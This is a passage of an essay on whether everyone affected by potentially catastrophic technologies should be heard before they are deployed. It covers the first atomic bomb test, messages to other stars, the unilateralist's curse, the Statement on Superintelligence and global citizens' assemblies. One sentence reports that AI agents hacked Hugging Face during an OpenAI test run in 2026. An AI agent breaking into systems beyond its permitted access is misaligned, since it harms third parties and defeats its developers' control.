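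Missed benefits and dangerous precautions don't defeat the argument. If anything, they give people more reasons to want a say, since going ahead with the technology, stopping it and policing it could each change their lives. They also mean that not everyone will necessarily use that say to object. A patient, a herder and a civil libertarian might all agree that the decision concerns them but ask for different things.

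### Being heard, voting and refusing

The weakest claim the argument could support is that everyone should be heard. Gould says that decision-makers need to hear directly from the distant people they will affect, because imagining the effects isn't enough. In practice, people would have to learn about the danger in a language they understand, be able to respond, and get an answer from somebody who could still change the decision. The objections about selection committees, foreigners and self-government do little to weaken this claim.

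An equal vote needs more justification. The Roman maxim covers what touches all *similarly*, and extinction would affect everyone in much the same way, since each person has one life to lose. But the benefits and the lesser dangers are spread unevenly. Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* contrasts giving everyone affected an equal chance to take part with giving each person influence in proportion to her stake. Equal votes are at least simpler, since a proportional system would have to weigh a dying patient's hope of a cure against a young woman's sixty remaining years, and people would never agree on the weights.

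Gould notes that in a global vote, one person among billions could contribute almost nothing to the result, and Stilz doubts that people voting on such a scale would have the information and media they need to use their voice well. A vote also might not protect the losers. A bare majority of 8 billion people could approve a risk that nearly 4 billion had voted against. If Hansson is right that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, losing a vote doesn't obviously cancel that right.

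Giving each person a veto would amount to a ban. If one person in a million refused, 8,000 people would refuse, and one would be enough. Individual vetoes are also lopsided, because they let a frightened person stop a technology but give a sick person no way to stop a ban. If both had a veto, neither could change anything, and the outcome would depend on what was already under way.

Some people will conclude that rights would protect them better than any form of participation. Joseph Carens, writing about immigration in Fung and Gray's book, argues that what is decided usually matters more than who takes part. A law against building anything that might kill everyone would help the herder more than an invitation to comment would. But no law can forbid every chance of disaster, so somebody has to decide how small a chance is acceptable, and the herder has as good a claim as anyone to be heard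 on that.

The argument therefore supports giving everyone a hearing, but not necessarily an equal vote, and it counts against individual vetoes. A body acting for the whole world might still deserve a veto over the very worst risks, if people could create one they had reason to trust. The argument doesn't settle how soon people must be heard or through what institutions.

In Stephenson's novel, the people in the path of the storms had no lawful way to put their case to anyone who could stop the gun. On this argument, McHooligan and the United States government owed them at least a hearing, though a hearing might not have been enough for the country that sent soldiers to Texas.

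## When the whole population must be heard

Consent has to come before the first irreversible step, which falls at different stages for different technologies. A hearing would do little for the people in the path of McHooligan's storms if it were held after the gun had been firing for thirty years.

| Technology | Step after which a refusal comes too late | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror bacterium | Somebody makes one that can live outside the laboratory | Research |
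| First atomic bomb | The first explosion, if it could have ignited the air | Testing |
| Gene drive that can spread without limit | The first field trial | Testing and release at once |
| Radio message to other stars | Transmission | Release |
| Stratospheric geoengineering | Hiding so much warming that stopping would be dangerous | Wide use |
| AI more capable than any human | Disputed | Research, testing or release |

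Geoengineering comes late in the table because a country could safely stop after one season, but perhaps not after fifty years. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, explains that if a war or pandemic prevented people from replenishing the particles, temperatures would rise quickly toward the level they would have reached without geoengineering. The rapid warming would hit a population already struggling with the war or pandemic, and Baum thinks this could cause human extinction.

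People disagree about whether the danger from AI begins when a company trains a system, uses it internally or sells it. Governance that starts at release probably starts too late. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test run, as Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement*.

Whatever the stage, the hearing has to begin while refusal is still realistic, usually before the developer has spent most of the money. It also has to end before the irreversible step.

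### The first atomic bomb

In July 1945 an American team of physicists, engineers and soldiers was about to test the first atomic bomb in New Mexico. Some of the physicists had worried that it might set the atmosphere on fire and end life on Earth.

Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the atomic bomb made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air faster than the heat could escape, the reaction would keep spreading. When the idea first came up, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the remark.

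The physicists' calculations were reassuring. Three of them later wrote a report showing that the hot air would always lose energy faster than the reaction produced it, even if nitrogen was far more reactive than they had reason to think. But they ended by calling for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". Baum takes this line as a sign of how the physicists felt before the test in July 1945, but the report dates from 1946, so it is only indirect evidence.

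The Manhattan Project's scientists judged the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and its scientific and military leaders went ahead. They could not have consulted the public without revealing the bomb to Japan, and most of the people who would have died had never heard of nuclear fission. But the physicists could have asked a few senior elected officials how small a chance of ending the world was acceptable, since physicists have no special authority on that question. There seems to be no record that they did.

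Secrecy was a weaker excuse a year later, when the United States prepared to explode a bomb underwater in a test it had announced in advance. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel prizewinner who admitted he knew little nuclear physics, worried that the explosion might ignite the sea. He also feared a public backlash against science if people learned that the case for safety rested on flimsy evidence. His warning reached the general in charge of the bomb project, but it isn't clear that it changed anything.

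The first nuclear test, in 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere, and neither did any of the more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since. According to Baum, physicists now understand very well why they could not have. A worldwide consultation would therefore have delayed the test over a danger that didn't exist. But the safe outcome is weak evidence that the decision was made well, because no one would have survived to observe a catastrophic one.

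### Messages to other stars

In 1974, when there was no war and no need for secrecy, the astronomer Frank Drake and colleagues used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message towards a cluster of stars 25,000 light years away. The message described human bodies and astronomy, among other things.

Some people hope that extraterrestrials would share scientific knowledge or help solve our problems, while others fear that they would enslave or kill us. Baum says that nobody knows enough to tell who is right, and that this was still true in 2014. By then, several groups had sent messages to closer stars.

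The people with access to the telescope decided to send the message. They could easily have published the plan first and asked for objections, perhaps through astronomers' associations or the United Nations. A year's delay would hardly have mattered, since a reply would take at least 50,000 years to arrive.

But consulting everyone alive in 1974 would not have included the people most at risk, who won't be born for thousands of years. Messages to nearby stars are different, because an answer could arrive within the lifetime of the senders' children.

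Consulting the whole world about every message also seems excessive. A message can cause harm only if extraterrestrials exist, receive it, are hostile and can act on it across an enormous distance. Baum helped analyse the risks of Lone Signal, a 2013 project that paid him for the work. The analysis found no significant risk, because the transmissions were no stronger than the radio and television signals that already leak into space. A sensible rule would allow such weak signals and require wider agreement for much stronger ones. Laypeople also have more to contribute here than they would have in 1945. No expert can calculate the chance that extraterrestrials are hostile, so the decision depends mostly on how people feel about taking an unknown risk.

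### Why the most optimistic group decides

Anyone with a powerful enough transmitter can send a message into space, even if every other group that could do so has decided not to. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. Several groups, all wanting what is best for the world, can each take a step that would affect everybody. Each group judges the step separately and might be wrong. The group that thinks most highly of the step takes it, whatever the others think. An auction has the same problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

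Suppose the step is harmful, and each group has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. A single group holds back 95% of the time. Two groups both hold back about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). With *N* groups, each with a chance of error *p*, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The last column shows how often a majority would make the same mistake if the groups voted and followed the result.

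| Groups able to act | Chance that at least one acts | Chance that a majority wrongly approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 64% | About one in two billion |

The groups in the third row are each no more reckless than the one in the first, so the danger grows only because there are more of them. If some also hope to make money from the step, *p* is probably higher than it would be for groups that care only about the common good.

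The figures depend on the groups making their mistakes independently. If all twenty relied on the same faulty study, they would tend to be wrong together, and a vote would protect the world much less than it does in the table.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. The groups could share their evidence, though they may still disagree afterwards. A group that can't talk to the others could require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In one version of their model, two groups should each act only if the estimated benefit is more than about half the typical error in their estimates, and four groups only if it is as large as the typical error. The groups could also agree to let one body decide. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias towards action, although everyone would then depend on that person's judgement.

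This is a strong argument for deciding together, but it doesn't show that the public should take part. Five laboratories could cut the risk from 23% to about 0.12% by voting among themselves in private.

Bostrom and colleagues raise two reasons for a wider vote but don't settle the matter. The first is moral and is the all-affected principle again. If two of three groups favour a step, but nearly all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it, a vote among the three seems unfair. The second reason is accuracy. A vote among the groups able to take the step leaves out those that never developed the ability because they decided years ago that it was a bad idea. For example, a vote among companies building very powerful AI would leave out everyone who decided not to start one. Adding independent specialists would correct for this, so only the moral reason requires including the public.

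People also object that acting alone has often been good for the world. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, emphasizes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history may not support their advice. But Bostrom and colleagues also argue that people may remember the successes better than the failures. One failure was Thomas Austin's decision to bring a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm.

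*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) argues that a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later tests exist to catch dangerous drugs. Mistaken optimism does little damage when somebody else can still stop the project. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three descriptions. Someone who wants to act alone should therefore have a good deal of freedom early on, but very little at a step that nobody can reverse.

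### Dangerous knowledge

Asking 8 billion people about a technology requires telling them about it, and sometimes that information is dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them want to keep it secret, but one mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. A public hearing could spread dangerous information in the same way, even if the people holding it meant well.

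In the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how the hydrogen bomb worked. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, thought this secrecy let a small security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries build the weapon.

Their complaint about secrecy was reasonable, but readers could discuss the policy without knowing the mechanism. A person can have an informed opinion about how many nuclear bombs her country should own, or whether it should test them in the atmosphere, without knowing how to make one. Similarly, people could decide whether anyone should ever make an airborne form of HIV, and what benefit to vaccine research might justify it, without seeing its genetic sequence.

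A hearing could deal with purposes and limits while a few outside specialists examine the technical details. The specialists would publish their estimates of the danger and of how many people might be able to copy the work. The drawback is that everyone else has to trust them. Developers would also be tempted to call a fact dangerous when it is only embarrassing, so somebody outside the project should decide what stays secret.

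This doesn't work if the idea alone is enough to help an enemy. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might allow a chain reaction, and at first he told nobody. Even asking the public "Should we build a bomb out of uranium?" would have been hazardous that year. The best protection in such cases is a general rule agreed on earlier, such as a ban on making any germ more contagious than its natural form, because people can apply it without revealing a particular discovery. This is another reason to start early, since discussing a whole class of experiments reveals very little before anyone has done one.

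### Delay and deadlock

Waiting can also kill people. In 1945 American leaders believed that the bomb could spare them a long and bloody invasion of Japan, so a year of consultation might have led to many more deaths, although the bomb itself killed people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Baum compares such choices to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. A comfortable person would refuse, but someone penniless who would soon die without treatment might play.

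He also asks what people should do if an AI system had a 50% chance of killing everyone, but humanity had a 60% chance of dying out from something else without it. The answer depends largely on how soon the other dangers would strike. If the 60% is spread evenly over a century, waiting ten years carries only about a 9% risk. Waiting would then improve humanity's chance of survival if it cut the risk from AI to below about 45%. This assumes that a successful AI system would remove the other dangers, and all the numbers are invented. Still, the example shows that a large danger from doing nothing doesn't always justify going ahead now.

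Holding a hearing early can avoid much of the harm caused by delay. If a hearing on a life-saving treatment starts only when the treatment is ready, people will die while it goes on, but a hearing held during development needn't delay the treatment at all. Organisers can also set a deadline and let people go on using safer versions in the meantime. In an emergency, a small accountable body might have to decide first and explain itself later, but this is a poor arrangement for a step that might kill everyone.

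Baum also suggests making people less desperate. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions, for example, makes geoengineering less tempting and would make the rebound less severe if geoengineering ever stopped abruptly.

A right to refuse can also lead to deadlock. The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one of several groups can block a step. If each of twenty governments has a 5% chance of wrongly vetoing a step that would be good for the world, the chance that at least one vetoes it is again 64%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions.

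Requiring a large majority spread across several regions would prevent a single government from blocking everything. The rules could also require those who refuse to say what would change their minds, and could let a refusal lapse after five years unless renewed.

People also need to agree in advance on what happens if they can't reach a decision, because something will happen either way. If the step is easy to reverse, the developer could go ahead and stop later if necessary. If it might be catastrophic and permanent, the developer should wait until enough people approve it.

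### The Statement on Superintelligence

A campaign about AI makes this demand. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last at least until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

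Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. One signatory argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus, everyone will share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits.

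The statement uses the word "prohibition", and safety measures alone would not satisfy its second condition. But one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

### What would count as public buy-in

The statement doesn't specify whose support is needed, how much of it, or who would decide that it exists. An opinion poll that the institute published on the same day gives some idea of what people think now. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development.

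Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, overstated the result when he concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% must include people who had no opinion, and may include some who want rapid development with a few rules. The poll also covered only the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. The poll is good evidence that the second condition was not met in October 2025, but it doesn't show what would meet it.

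People could apply very different standards and all say they were using the ordinary meaning of "strong public buy-in". Suppose a company wants to go ahead in 2030. It might cite a poll in which 55% of Americans say yes, taken a week after its AI system found a new cancer drug. A government might cite a vote in its parliament. A critic might insist on 80% support in every region of the world, among people who have spent months studying the question. The company's standard would be easy to meet with a good advertising campaign, while the critic's might be impossible to meet.

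The advertising campaign is a realistic worry. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement, remembers hearing people there say things like "We need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because otherwise the public would be angry and not let the company build it. His recollection appears in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blog post by another signatory.

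It would be better to settle the test before there is a product to sell. People should be asked about a particular plan and its safeguards, after the scientists have reported. They should be asked more than once, so that a week of excitement or panic doesn't decide the result. The result should have to hold well beyond one country, and somebody other than the developer should announce it. The exact percentage probably matters less than any of these conditions.

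### The case against the statement

Dean Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made the critics' case in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate that Shapira hosted. His first objection is that a law would have to define superintelligence, and might then ban systems that most people would want. He imagines one that has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and is better than any human at coding and legal reasoning, but is not especially dangerous. The institute's own wording shows the difficulty, since its press release describes superintelligence as beating all humans at "most cognitive tasks", while the text accompanying the statement says "essentially all". Ball's imagined system might meet the first definition but not the second.

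He also argues that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. If so, scientists would have to break the prohibition to reach the consensus needed to lift it. Exempting one approved group would give that group a monopoly, perhaps a global one, which could be dangerous in itself.

Others doubt the prohibition would ever end. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence* argues that neither condition can be cleanly met, so the ban would in effect be permanent. A commenter on the blog post asked whether any technology had ever met both. The polio vaccine of the 1950s arguably came close, but only after researchers had made it and tested it on a great many children, which rather supports Ball's point. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* adds that under a ban only people willing to break the law would develop superintelligence,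 and everyone else would lack a good system to defend them against a bad one.

Tegmark replies to Ball that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could list harms that society won't accept and make companies show independent experts that their systems won't cause them. He says a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must first calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. His proposal deals fairly well with the problem of definition but is less convincing on testing, because engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands a machine cleverer than its makers.

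Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, avoid the definition in another way. Their draft treaty would prohibit training any AI system with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. They think inspectors could enforce this because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide. This partly answers the worry about outlaws, though better methods might let somebody do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up some benefits of AI and create some risk of authoritarian control, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

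Ball's objections are serious for anyone who wants to turn the statement directly into law, but weaker against its basic idea, that the answer should be no until somebody makes a good case for yes. Tegmark compares it to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters didn't have to define "child" and "labour" before saying it should stop.

But the more detailed proposals tend to leave out the public. In Tegmark's version, independent experts approve or reject each system. Scher and colleagues would start with a council of the United States and China, and would keep the halt until superintelligence can be developed safely. In September 2026 Aguirre, who now heads the Future of Life Institute, called on every country to adopt licensing, legal liability, a halt to the most dangerous capabilities and the exclusion of companies that don't comply. None of his four demands mentions public consent.

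## Ways the world's population could take part

Treaties and licensing schemes can easily leave out public consent because there is no established way to ask 8.2 billion people for it. Several institutions and campaigns are trying to create one. The table compares their approaches as of October 2026.

| Route | Whose views it carries | What power it has | What it has achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments at the United Nations | 193 governments, with advice from experts | They can agree on rules if enough of them want to | A scientific panel and a first worldwide meeting on AI, but no binding rules |
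| A global citizens' assembly | A lottery sample of laypeople | Whatever governments or companies promise it | One online assembly, on climate, in 2021 |
| Local assemblies that feed into international talks | People in the places that hold them | A chance to persuade delegates | A campaign, with a toolkit in preparation |
| Opinion polls | A sample of people who answer without preparation | None directly | Good evidence of public unease in the United States |
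| Consultation through AI systems | Users who choose to answer | Whatever the company running it allows | Several large pilots |

### Governments speaking for their people

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and not as delegates of their countries. They summarise the evidence on AI without recommending particular policies, and published their first report in July 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments to discuss AI with one another and with companies, researchers and campaign groups. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Neither body can make binding rules, and neither deals with military uses of AI.

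The arrangement resembles Harvey Brooks's division of labour between experts and laypeople, except that government officials mostly fill the laypeople's role. Campaign groups could contribute to the Dialogue, but laypeople seem to have had no regular place in it. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to give them one, held events in Geneva that July and launched a white paper. On 31 July it published recommendations on how the next Dialogue could support a track for citizens, which suggests that none existed yet. The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027, which is a long wait given how fast AI is developing.

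Governments also represent people unevenly. About 90 of the UN's 193 member states have fewer than 8.2 million inhabitants each. Together they contain roughly 3% of the world's population but cast nearly half the votes in the General Assembly. Many of the other 97% live under governments they cannot vote out.

Even an elected government may disagree with its voters about a particular technology. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins". Even if voters knew his views on technology when they elected him, they were also choosing policies on taxes, immigration and everything else, so an election is weak evidence of what they think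 of AI.

Christopher Nathan and Keith Hyams, who interviewed researchers about governing their own work, also asked officials whether governments attend to the worst risks. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), they spoke to 16 people between late 2019 and 2020. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. All dealt with AI or biotechnology, though not all worked on catastrophes.

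Most were pessimistic. A UN policy lead on health security said early in 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". In late 2019 a senior government adviser compared pandemics to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and feared that countries would prepare properly only after something terrible had happened. An author of AI policy wasn't sure what governments would do in a large international AI crisis.

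The officials gave two explanations. Some blamed incentives. Health agencies struggle to get steady funding for emergencies that may not come, and international civil servants have to satisfy member states, follow the daily news and compete with other UN agencies for money. In a crisis, each government's first duty is to its own citizens, whatever agreements it has signed. Others thought politicians had no time. One compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who can think only about whatever comes next.

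The second explanation is more hopeful, because one person at the right moment can sometimes get a neglected risk onto the agenda. An interviewee described persuading a senior member of a congressman or senator's staff to change a few words in a directive, which directed a significant amount of money to research on the ethics of one such risk. The interviewee added that the elected member didn't really care about the issue or understand it. This may have been an excellent use of public money, but it is a strange way to represent voters, who knew nothing of the change.

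Sixteen interviews can't show what officials in general think, and these took place before ChatGPT and most of the current political attention to AI. But the incentives the officials described remain. Governments are still indispensable, because nobody else can inspect a data centre against its owner's wishes or send a developer to prison. The other routes matter mainly as ways to tell governments, and the companies they regulate, what people want.

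### The Global Assembly of 2021

A citizens' assembly gathers laypeople by lottery, gives them time and evidence, and asks them for recommendations. The first one for the whole world, the 2021 Global Assembly, brought together 100 people to discuss the climate and ecological crisis.

Because there is no list of everyone alive to draw names from, the organisers began with a lottery of places. They picked 100 points on the map, with densely populated areas more likely to come up, and asked a local organisation near each point to recruit several willing people. A second lottery then chose one person per place so that the whole group roughly matched the world's population in age, sex, education and attitude to climate change.

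The members met online for about 68 hours between October and December. Many needed an interpreter, and some needed a local host to provide a computer and internet connection. The organisers also paid members for their time, because otherwise only people who could afford to give it up would have taken part. Interpreters, local hosts and payments to members probably account for much of a global assembly's cost, but spending less on them would exclude the poorest members first.

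The members produced a declaration, and the organisers presented a version of it at COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow, that November. An independent evaluation led by Nicole Curato, then at the University of Canberra, found that people across the world with very different lives and languages could deliberate together, but that the assembly had little influence on the summit. This is unsurprising, because no government had promised to act on the result and the members were still meeting a month after the summit ended.

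The 2021 assembly is good evidence that a global assembly is possible, but not that governments will listen to one. Organisers have since tried to create a permanent successor. Democracy Without Borders reported plans to launch one at a UN summit in September 2024. In March 2025, Patel and Wilson wrote in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that people were setting one up, which would begin with climate again and turn to other subjects later.

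### What a thousand people can represent

If an assembly on AI had 1,000 seats, each would represent about 8.2 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. A country's expected number of seats would be its population divided by 8.2 million. The last column shows the chance that a simple lottery would give the country no seats.

| Country | Population | Expected seats | Chance of no seat |
|---|---|---|---|
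| India | 1.46 billion | 178 | Practically none |
| United States | 347 million | 42 | Practically none |
| Burkina Faso | 24 million | 2.9 | 5% |
| Sweden | 10.6 million | 1.3 | 27% |
| Norway | 5.6 million | 0.7 | 51% |
| Fiji | 0.93 million | 0.1 | 89% |
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

The roughly 90 countries with fewer than 8.2 million people would each get less than one seat on average. The Saami, some 80,000 people whose council helped stop the SCoPEx balloon, would have about a 1 in 100 chance of a seat.

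The organisers could give each UN member state one seat and share out the remaining 807 by population. Tuvalu would have one seat for 10,000 people, while India would have about one for every 10 million, so a Tuvaluan would have around a thousand times as much representation as an Indian. This matters a great deal if the members vote and the result is close, but less if the assembly is collecting concerns, because a Tuvaluan may raise one that nobody else has thought of.

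A lottery represents opinions much better than it represents countries. If half the world favours a slower pace, a random sample of 1,000 people will almost always show between 47% and 53% in favour. This margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population, so 1,000 people can represent the world about as accurately as Sweden. A sample of 100 has a margin of about 10 percentage points either way. It also has a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up 1% of humanity, while a sample of 1,000 would practically never miss it.

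These figures assume that everyone chosen by lottery agrees to come, but many refuse. Those who accept probably have more free time and stronger opinions. Organisers can correct for age or education because they know how these vary across the population, but they can't easily correct for curiosity or for trust in strangers at the door.

The margins of error also apply only before the members start talking. If a speaker wins over the room on the second day, 900 votes for her position partly reflect her influence, not 900 independent judgements. The organisers could instead run five separate assemblies of 200 people, each with different speakers. If all five reached the same conclusion, a single persuasive expert would be a much less likely explanation.

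The argument that a catastrophic technology concerns everyone supports giving each person a hearing, but an assembly of 1,000 people hears only one person in 8.2 million. Even if organisers drew a new thousand every year for 80 years, a person's chance of serving would be about 1 in 100,000. Everyone would have an equal chance of being heard and some assurance that people like them will take part. That is worth having, although someone who lives beside a test site would reasonably want more. An assembly should therefore take written or recorded evidence from anyone and publish its answers to the main points.

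### An assembly on the pace of frontier AI

In September 2026, Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, proposed a global citizens' assembly to help control how fast companies develop the most capable AI systems (*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore 2026). Several heads of AI companies had just agreed that the pace of this development needed to be managed, but each company fears that its rivals will carry on if it slows down. The American and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other.

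Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a problem that game theorists borrowed from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. All of them would prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave may as well leave first. The stag represents a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare represents a temporary lead.

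An example with invented numbers shows why trust matters. Suppose holding back is worth 10 to a company if all its rivals also hold back, and nothing if any of them races. Racing is worth 6 whatever the rivals do. The company should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that every rival will too. If it has five rivals and thinks each is 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all five do is about 59% (0.9^5), so it races. If it thought each was 95% likely to, the chance would be about 77% and it would hold back. A fairly small gain in trust changes the result without anyone forcing the companies to hold back.

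But the situation might not be a stag hunt. If racing while everyone else holds back were worth 15, a company would do best to race no matter what it expected the others to do, and proof that they were holding back would only make racing more tempting. President Trump's remark suggests that he sees the contest with China more or less this way. Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. So whether their proposal could work depends heavily on whether the people in charge believe this.

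Landemore and Tang think trust requires a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness whom all sides believe. Outside evaluators could verify this, and some companies have promised them access. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the thresholds they apply, so a rival company has little reason to trust them, and a rival government has even less. An assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments would have no side to favour.

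People could trust the members' motives but not their account of the facts, because a bus driver from Lagos or a nurse from Osaka can't tell whether a company is secretly training a larger model. The members would depend on evaluators who reported to the assembly and could enter laboratories in both China and the United States, and only governments can arrange that access. The American government would also want to know that officials in Beijing hadn't selected the Chinese members. An assembly seems better suited to deciding what pace of development people would accept, and what they would want in return for more risk, than to certifying that anyone is keeping to that pace.

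Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas had earlier proposed a way to give participants more direct power. According to Democracy Without Borders, they suggested replacing the appointed members of OpenAI's board with an assembly drawn from all over the world, or adding such an assembly to the board. Its members could then influence OpenAI from inside, but their influence would be limited to that company.

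### Local assemblies and the example of Taiwan

Citizens' Track wants local "community assemblies" to discuss AI and pass their conclusions to international meetings, alongside global deliberation. About thirty organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India and Ugandan Women in AI. In September 2026 it held workshops online and in San Francisco and Washington to design a toolkit for people who want to run an assembly.

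Meetings in village halls cost much less than a global assembly and can include far more people. If 10,000 places each held a meeting for 50 people, half a million would take part. But they would be people who like going to meetings and live where someone is willing to organise one, so their combined votes would be weak evidence of what the wider population thinks. Local assemblies are more useful for finding out what matters to people, such as whether a hospital should tell patients when software has read their scans. The campaign hasn't yet shown that international delegates will change anything as a result.

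Taiwan has gone further within one country. According to Tang, the digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers in 2024 to ask what to do about online deception. Scammers were using AI to put well-known people's faces into fake investment advertisements. Organisers picked about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population, and they talked by video in groups of about ten, with software helping to run the discussions. They favoured requiring platforms to verify who had paid for an advertisement and holding platforms responsible if they didn't. The legislature put much of this into law within months.

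Taiwan's process was quicker and more effective than anything a global body has managed. But the ministry that asked the question could also draft the law, nearly everyone shared a language, and almost everyone dislikes scammers. None of these conditions would hold for a worldwide assembly on whether to slow down AI. Taiwan's experience supports only the narrower claim that a group chosen by lottery can quickly agree on useful advice when a body with power has asked for it and intends to use it.

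### Polls and conversations with chatbots

A poll can reach people in many countries within a week, but they may be reacting to a statement they have never thought about. The five American polls that Hendrix compares each used different wording, which may explain part of the gap between 55% and 77%. The polls' general agreement is still strong evidence of unease, but they are much less help in choosing a policy. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, notes that nearly eight in ten Americans think the government urgently needs to regulate AI, but they don't agree on what to tackle first or whom to trust with it. Frazier (2026), introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, similarly says that polls give only broad indications of how people might judge particular proposals.

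An AI system can ask follow-up questions and explain terms in dozens of languages. Landemore proposes using this as the fast part of a larger plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026).

1. Within months, chatbots ask people everywhere what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. The answers go into a draft "constitution" for AI, which records where regions disagree.
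2. People discuss the draft with one another online in real time, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
3. Over several years, countries hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, then ratifies, amends or replaces the text.

She would prefer to start with in-person assemblies but thinks there may not be time. If AI advances faster than expected, the world would at least have the first draft.

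Companies have already tried parts of the plan. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on those principles. In some areas the model gave less biased answers than Anthropic's standard model. Anthropic later used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries in one week. In Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality, almost 6,500 people from 32 countries talked in small groups.

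But the companies didn't hand over any power. Landemore points out that a small team at Anthropic, advised by a few outside experts and the model itself, wrote the new constitution the company published for its models in January 2026. She also advised an OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to develop ways of gathering public input, and says it fell far short of what a company of that size could do. The pilots are good evidence that AI systems can collect opinions on a vast scale, but they also show how easily a company can collect opinions without changing what it does.

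More than a billion people use ChatGPT each month, but they are an incomplete sample, making up only about an eighth of the world's population. The rest include nearly everyone without a phone or electricity, such as the herder who shares the risk and may never see the benefits. The software can also distort what people tell it. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. Such a model might summarise a devout farmer's answer in a way he wouldn't recognise.

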